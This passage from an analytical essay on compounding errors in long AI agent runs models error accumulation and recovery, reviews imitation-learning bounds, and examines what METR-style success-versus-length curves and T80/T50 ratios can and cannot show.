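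With four open errors, the probability of a new error is 0.23 and the probability of a repair is 0.25, so the number of open errors tends to fall. With five, the probability of a new error is 0.28, so the number tends to rise. Suppose the run fails when ten errors are open. At that point, new errors are about twice as likely as repairs.

The number of open errors is a random walk whose step probabilities depend on how many errors are already open. The gambler's ruin formula for such walks gives the probability that the agent reaches ten open errors before it has fixed them all. The formula uses s_k = 0.25/(0.03 + 0.05k), the probability of fixing an error divided by the probability of making a new one when k errors are open.

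| Open errors | Chance of a new error | Chance of reaching ten before getting clean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 2% |
| 2 | 13% | 8% |
| 3 | 18% | 21% |
| 4 | 23% | 37% |
| 5 | 28% | 56% |
| 6 | 33% | 72% |
| 8 | 43% | 93% |

The chance of recovery falls gradually around the tipping point. An agent with four open errors still fails the run more than a third of the time, and one with five still clears all its errors 44% of the time.

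A clean agent's next error leads to collapse about once in 49 times. Because the agent rarely crosses the tipping point, and its prospects return to what they were at the start whenever it gets clean again, the hazard is nearly constant. It starts at zero and settles at about 0.05% per step. The run lasts 1,966 steps on average, and T50 is about 1,370. The ratio T80/T50 is 0.34, close to the 0.32 of a constant hazard, so one could not tell from a success curve that errors were making further errors more likely.

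The effect of open errors on the chance of new ones would be visible in individual runs. A spell of errors that ends in recovery lasts about 6 steps, while one that ends in collapse takes about 39 steps to go from the first open error to the tenth. A run of average length is therefore mostly healthy until its last forty steps. If open errors did not make new ones more likely, ten would accumulate only after about 8 billion steps on average.

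The best way to improve the agent also changes.

| Change | New errors exceed repairs from | T50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 open errors | 1,370 steps |
| Halve the 3% error rate of a clean agent | 5 open errors | 4,000 steps |
| Halve the effect of each open error | 9 open errors | 25,000 steps |
| Double the repair rate | 10 open errors | 65,000 steps |

In the three-state model, halving the error rate helped most and doubling the repair rate helped least. The order reverses here because a run collapses only when many errors accumulate faster than the agent repairs them, and faster repair makes each step of that accumulation less likely. The exact lengths in the last two rows depend on counting a run as lost at ten errors.

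### When an earlier error helps

Duan and colleagues found contrary evidence. In their study, agents that had repaired one error were more likely to repair later errors of the same type than of other types. They analyzed 613 pairs of errors, and in 200 of these both errors were of the same type. Across all the pairs, agents repaired about 57% of the later errors, compared with 52% of all errors in the dataset, so a repaired error in the history does not seem to make later repairs harder.

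In the model, if experience raised the repair rate from 0.25 to 0.30, the average run would last about 4,440 steps instead of 1,966.

However, the result does not contradict self-conditioning, which concerns uncorrected errors, because the earlier error in every pair had already been repaired. The pairs offer no comparison with uncorrected errors, and they measure the chance of repair, not the chance of a new error. In the 200 same-type pairs, the agent had already fixed the same kind of mistake once, so it may have learned the repair without learning to avoid the mistake. Similarly, the notes in Pakhomov and colleagues' experiment gave the agent a history that contained both the mistake and its correction, and this helped it.

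### Bounds from imitation learning

Robotics researchers studied compounding errors before language-model agents existed. In imitation learning, a program learns to act by copying an expert's recorded choices. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the program's mistakes lead it into situations the recordings do not cover, and that the bound on how much worse it performs than the expert grows with the square of the task length.

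Suppose the learner chooses wrongly with probability ε in the situations the expert meets, and the loss at each step is at most 1. Over T steps, the learner departs from the expert with probability at most Tε. A departure adds at most T to the total loss, so the expected extra loss is at most T × Tε = T²ε.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a better bound when mistakes are recoverable. Here ε is the error rate in the situations the learner itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right after it. Switching from the learner to the expert one step earlier changes the expected cost by at most uε, so the extra cost over T steps is at most uTε. If the expert can get back on course within a few steps, u does not depend on T and the bound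 grows linearly in T. If a mistake is irreversible, u can be as large as T, and the bound is quadratic again.

Their paper also cites an example by Kääriäinen in which the number of mistakes really does grow quadratically at first. The expected number is

T/2 − [1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)]/(4ε) + 1/2.

This equals the number of wrong steps in a chain that moves between right and wrong with probability ε in either direction. The table uses ε = 0.001 and, for the linear bound, u = 5.

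| Steps T | Quadratic bound T²ε | Kääriäinen's example | Linear bound uTε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 10 | 4.7 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 284 | 5 |

In Kääriäinen's example, q and r both stay fixed at ε. Mistakes accumulate because the learner almost never repairs them, so quadratic growth in the number of mistakes is not evidence that errors raise the chance of new errors.

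In the open-errors model, each error made from the clean state leads to about 6 steps with errors open, plus a 2% chance of losing all the remaining steps. With fewer than about 300 steps left, the steps with errors open make up most of the expected loss, and the total loss grows roughly in proportion to the task length T. On longer tasks, the chance of losing the remaining steps matters more, and the total loss grows faster than T until most runs have failed.

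Ross and colleagues' remedy, an algorithm called DAgger, lets the learner act, asks the expert what the learner should have done in the situations it reached, and adds the answers to the training data. The learner then trains on the situations its own mistakes create. Training agents on recoveries from their own failures is a closely related method.

The extra cost need not grow quadratically, even without such corrections. The quadratic bound comes from Tε, the worst-case chance that the learner departs from the expert during a run. If training keeps the actual chance, δ, small over the whole run, the extra cost is at most Tδ. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the general argument allows δ to be as high as 0.1 and the extra cost as high as 10, but a learner that departs in only 2% of runs has an extra cost of at most 2.

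## What measured success-versus-length curves show

The chains and walks predict success curves of different shapes, and METR's time-horizon data are the best-known measurements to compare them with. Ord made the first such comparison in May 2025, using METR's original set of 170 tasks. For each of six agents, Ord drew a curve with a constant chance of failure per minute of human working time. These curves fitted some agents better than METR's logistic curves and others worse. Overall they fitted about as well, with one free parameter instead of two. Ord compared the fits on plots and called for a formal statistical test.

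If the hazard is constant, T80/T50 is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32, for every agent. METR reported a T80 of 15 minutes and a T50 of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered the difference within the margin of error.

A constant hazard fitted the human results less well. People succeeded on about half of the tasks that take an hour and a half, so a constant hazard predicts 6% success at 12 hours, but they succeeded on more than 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier failures. The curve also pools people of different ability, which would produce a slow decline even if each person had a constant hazard.

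The constant hazard doesn't show that agents are poor at recovering from mistakes, although Ord interpreted it that way. The three-state agent with r = 0.25 repairs most of its errors, yet its hazard is nearly constant after the first ten steps.

### Hazards that fall with task length

Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, in which the chance of success on a task of length t is

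exp(−(t/λ)^k).

The scale λ sets how long a task an agent can handle. The hazard is constant when k = 1 and falls with task length when k is below 1. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for humans. Better models had a larger λ but no consistent change in k.

This result persuaded Ord to drop the assumption of a constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). For a Weibull curve with shape parameter k, T80/T50 is 0.32^(1/k), which gives 0.28 at k = 0.9, 0.15 at k = 0.6 and 0.05 for humans.

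METR's logistic curve implies a falling hazard too. It can be written as 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), and a T80/T50 of 0.25 corresponds to β = 1. The curve is then h/(h + t), a power law whose hazard shrinks towards zero. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this curve and Ord's exponential are close at the lengths where most of the evidence lies. METR's curve gives a success rate of 80% at 15 minutes and 33% at two hours, and Ord's gives 84% and 24%. But at ten hours, METR's gives 9% and Ord's gives 0.09%.

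The Weibull and logistic curves are much harder to tell apart. In Hamilton's comparison, each was the better fit for seven of the fourteen language models. In March 2026, METR tested eleven alternatives to its standard curve by how well they predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fit, and the Weibull did about as well as most of the logistic versions. The eleven did not include the plain exponential. The choice of curve matters at high reliability, where, according to Ord, the Weibull's 99% horizon is about a twentieth of the logistic's.

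These curves compare an agent's results on different tasks of different lengths, and don't track its progress within a task. They therefore don't directly support Hamilton's interpretation of the falling hazard, which is that agents get better during a task by overcoming problems. Hamilton also acknowledges that length and difficulty are almost inseparable in the data.

The falling hazard may come from measuring task length in human time. If the number of steps an agent needs grows as the 0.6th power of human time, a task that takes people ten times as long needs about four times as many steps. An agent with a constant hazard per step would then have a Weibull success curve with k = 0.6 when plotted against human time.

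### The measured ratio of T80 to T50

Besides Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the table includes three later agents. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports METR's figures for o3 and GPT-5. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from METR's March 2026 analysis, which implies a T80 of about 70 minutes.

| Agent | T50 | T80 | T80/T50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 |
| o3 | 92 minutes | 20 minutes | 0.22 |
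| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 719 minutes | about 70 minutes | 0.10 |

Much of the apparent fall in the ratio of T80 to T50 as agents improve may come from the fitting method. Until March 2026, METR's fit included a penalty that made every curve too shallow. METR says this generally lowered T80 and raised T50 for the strongest models, so the first three ratios are probably somewhat too low.

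Claude Opus 4.6's ratio of T80 to T50 depends heavily on a few failures on very easy tasks. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on such tasks, so each failure makes the fitted curve much shallower. When METR changed the data so that the agent passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, T50 dropped from 12 hours to 9 and T80 almost doubled to over two hours. The ratio more than doubled, with no change to the agent's results on longer tasks.

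Errors in the human times also lower the ratio. METR estimates that 80% of single human timings are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses are within a factor of four. If errors were this large and task lengths were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, an agent with an exactly constant hazard would have a measured ratio of about 0.28 if every task had one human timing, and 0.24 if every task had only a guess. Timing errors could therefore explain the whole gap between Ord's 0.32 and the 0.25 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

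Timing errors cannot explain all of the gap for Claude Opus 4.6. METR's rough correction for them gives it a T50 of 7 hours 38 minutes and a T80 of 1 hour 16 minutes, a T80/T50 ratio of 0.17. In METR's comparison, the curve that best predicted the left-out tasks has the same slope for every agent, and therefore the same ratio, about 0.19.

An error that stretches all human times equally would change the horizons but leave the ratio unchanged. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error as large as the differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

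Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, raises a different problem with using human time to measure task length. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, difficulty for AI was nearly the same for 2-minute tasks as for 30-minute tasks, and rose steadily with length outside that range. The T80 values of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and GPT-5 all fall inside the flat range, where a small change in success rate changes T80 a lot. Their T50 values are above it. The ratio between T50 and T80 for these agents therefore compares two lengths at which an extra minute of human time adds different amounts of difficulty.

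The data are weakest at the long end of the curve, where constant and falling hazards differ most. In METR's suite as of early 2026, no task was longer than 30 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's T50, and METR warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding. If the longest tasks are also the most open-ended, success will drop with length partly because the kind of work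 changes, and the shape of the curve will be weaker evidence of how errors accumulate.

### A claim of faster-than-geometric decay

Khanal and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion from separate measurements, reporting that success falls faster than the multiplication rule predicts. They ran ten open-weight models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, with three attempts per task under each of two harnesses, for 23,392 runs in all.

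A model's success rate on short tasks can be used to predict its rate on longer ones by treating a medium task as two short tasks and a long task as four. Qwen3 30B solved 75.8% of short tasks, which predicts 0.758⁴, or 33%, on long ones, but it solved only 22.2%. Mistral Nemo solved 53.5% of short tasks, which predicts 29% on medium ones, but it solved only 12.1%.

The next table shows the results of the same calculation, averaged over all ten models. It also extends the doubling by treating a very long task as eight short ones.

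| | Short | Medium | Long | Very long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human time | up to 5 minutes | 5 to 30 minutes | 30 to 120 minutes | 120 minutes or more |
| Measured success | 76.3% | 59.8% | 50.5% | 52.1% |
| Multiplication rule | 76.3% | 62.1% | 45.6% | 29.0% |

The measured average success rate is slightly below the rule on medium tasks, above it on long tasks, and far above it on very long ones. Only two of the ten models did worse than the rule on long tasks, and none did on very long tasks. Even the two models in the example did better than the rule on very long tasks, with Qwen3 30B solving 34.3% instead of the predicted 11% and Mistral Nemo solving 8.1% instead of 0.7%.

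The multipliers of two and four are also much smaller than the differences in human time. If every short task took the full five minutes, a two-hour task would equal 24 short ones, and the rule would predict a 0.13% success rate for Qwen3 30B. Measured success rates therefore drop steeply at first and then stay nearly level as tasks get longer. The rise from 50.5% to 52.1% is too small to be meaningful because each model's rate is uncertain by up to ten points.

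Khanal and colleagues attribute the supposed fast decay to positive correlation between errors, since a confused agent tends to stay confused. But positive correlation makes a run without errors more likely. If two steps each fail with probability ε, the chance that both succeed is (1 − ε)² plus the covariance of the two failures. Under the multiplication rule, the first error already fails the task, so staying confused afterward cannot lower success further. Success falls faster than under the rule only if the chance of error rises with the length of the task.

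Their other evidence points to such a rise, but suggests that harder tasks caused it. The share of GLM-4.5 Air's runs that ended before the agent finished the first subtask grew from 1% on short tasks to 25% on very long ones. Mistakes have little time to accumulate before a failure that early, so the long tasks were probably harder from the start.

The level stretch probably reflects the kinds of task in each group. Document tasks that take people 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while software tasks that take people just as long need 15 to 25. Average partial credit on document tasks barely changed, from 0.74 on short tasks to 0.71 on very long ones, whereas on software tasks it fell from 0.90 to 0.44. The three-state model predicts a level curve when errors never become fatal, but much of the level stretch here may come from tasks that take people a long time but need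 few tool calls from agents.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that success should fall more slowly than the multiplication rule predicts because only a few decisions in a long text matter. They divide the n tokens (the word fragments a model writes) into k key tokens, which depend on distant context, and the rest, whose error rate shrinks as context grows. The chance of a correct text is about (1 − e)^k, where e is the error rate on key tokens. This chance follows a power law if k grows as the logarithm of n and a stretched exponential if k grows as the square root of n. It levels off if k stops growing. The main measurement they cite, that about 9% of tokens are key, does not show that k grows more slowly than n. If the share stayed at 9%, the decay would still be exponential, only eleven times slower. They describe their decay curves as argued from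 supporting evidence, not fitted, and leave the link to an agent's steps for future work.

### The ratio in the three-state model

The three-state model shows what a T80/T50 below 0.32 could mean for an agent that recovers. After the first ten steps or so, its success curve is close to A(1 − m₁)^N, where m₁ is the slow decay rate and A is a constant that depends on how the evaluation scores the run. Setting this equal to 0.8 and to 0.5 and dividing the two lengths gives

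T80/T50 = ln(A/0.8) / ln(A/0.5).

The decay rate cancels in T80/T50, so the ratio depends only on A. For q = 0.03, r = 0.25 and b = 0.05, A is 1.014 if success means not having failed, and T80 and T50 are about 51 and 153 steps, a ratio of 0.34. If success also requires having no open error at the end, A is 0.921, because about 9% of the runs that would otherwise pass end with an open error. T80 and T50 are then about 30 and 132 steps, a ratio of 0.23.

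Open errors lower the ratio of T80 to T50 because they shorten both by about 18 steps. That is more than a third of the 48 steps a constant hazard would allow at 80% success, but only about an eighth of the 150 steps it would allow at 50%.

A few open errors are enough to match the measurements. A ratio of 0.25 requires an A of 0.936, meaning about 6% of runs fail for a reason unrelated to length. GPT-5's ratio of 0.18 requires about 11% of runs to fail this way. Open errors could cause these failures, but so could unclear instructions or a faulty scoring program.

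### Easy and hard tasks without recovery

A mixture of tasks can produce exactly the same curve from an agent that never recovers. For the agent that must be clean at the end, the full formula is

0.921 × 0.9954^N + 0.079 × 0.675^N.

Now suppose a second agent fails a task as soon as it makes an error. At every length, 92.1% of its tasks are easy, with a 0.46% chance of error per step, and 7.9% are hard, with a 32.5% chance per step. Its average success rate follows the same formula as the first agent's, so their curves are identical however much data an evaluator collects.

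The match holds for any rates where r is above zero and the larger decay rate is at most 1. When r is above zero, q lies between the two decay rates, so both weights in the clean-at-the-end formula are positive and add up to 1. The larger decay rate exceeds 1 only when recovery is extremely fast.

| Agent | Recovers from errors | T80/T50 |
|---|---|---|
| r = 0.25, clean at the end | Yes | 0.23 |
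| Easy and hard tasks, any error fatal | No | 0.23 |
| r = 0, clean at the end | No | 0.32 |
| r = 0.25, not failed | Yes | 0.34 |
| r = 0, not failed | No | 0.49 |

No mixture of constant hazards can produce a ratio above 0.32, so a higher ratio would rule out that explanation. It would not show that the agent recovers from errors, because the agent with the highest ratio in the table never repairs any. A single curve therefore cannot show whether an agent recovers.

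GPT-5 always solves some of METR's tasks and always fails others, which shows that tasks of a given length differ in difficulty. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* estimates the effect of this variation with a method from educational testing that gives each task its own difficulty. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, T80 is 21 minutes on tasks of average difficulty for their length but only 0.8 minutes on tasks picked at random, while T50 is the same in both cases. At short lengths, hard tasks lower the average success rate more than easy tasks can raise it, because success cannot exceed 100%.

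The 0.8-minute figure is probably too low. A statistician who works with METR replied that a similar model gave T80 values about twice as high as METR's own. The difference may come from tasks with no human timings. The lengths of these tasks are guesses, which add scatter that looks like variation in difficulty.

Ududec's *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling* models success in the same data as the product of the chances of doing each step well enough, given that the earlier steps went well. This allows the hazard to change with length. The model accounted for the similarities between AI models that METR's curve had left unexplained. Results within groups of tasks still rose and fell together, so something other than length makes some tasks harder than others.

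### Evidence that could show recovery

Repeated runs of the same task can reveal a mixture. The two agents with identical curves both succeed 80% of the time on 30-step tasks. If each agent tried every task eight times, the one that recovers would almost never fail all eight, while the other would fail all eight on about 8% of tasks. Real agents probably face mixed tasks and also recover from some errors, so this test can rule out one explanation for a low ratio but can't measure how much recovery there is.

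An experimenter can test recovery directly by planting an error. If a repairable error were planted after step 10 of a 30-step task, the agent with r = 0.25 would be clean at the end 71% of the time, compared with 84% if nothing had gone wrong by step 10. The agent without recovery would never be clean at the end. Lim and colleagues came close to this design in their phone-app experiments, where agents took over a run just before or just after an error.

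Researchers could estimate q, r and b for the agent's own errors, which may differ from planted errors, by labeling the steps in some runs, provided that the labels record whether earlier damage remains. They could then use these rates to predict the success curve for other tasks, with length measured in required steps. Tran-Truong and Le's held-out predictions covered only step budgets and simulated runs.
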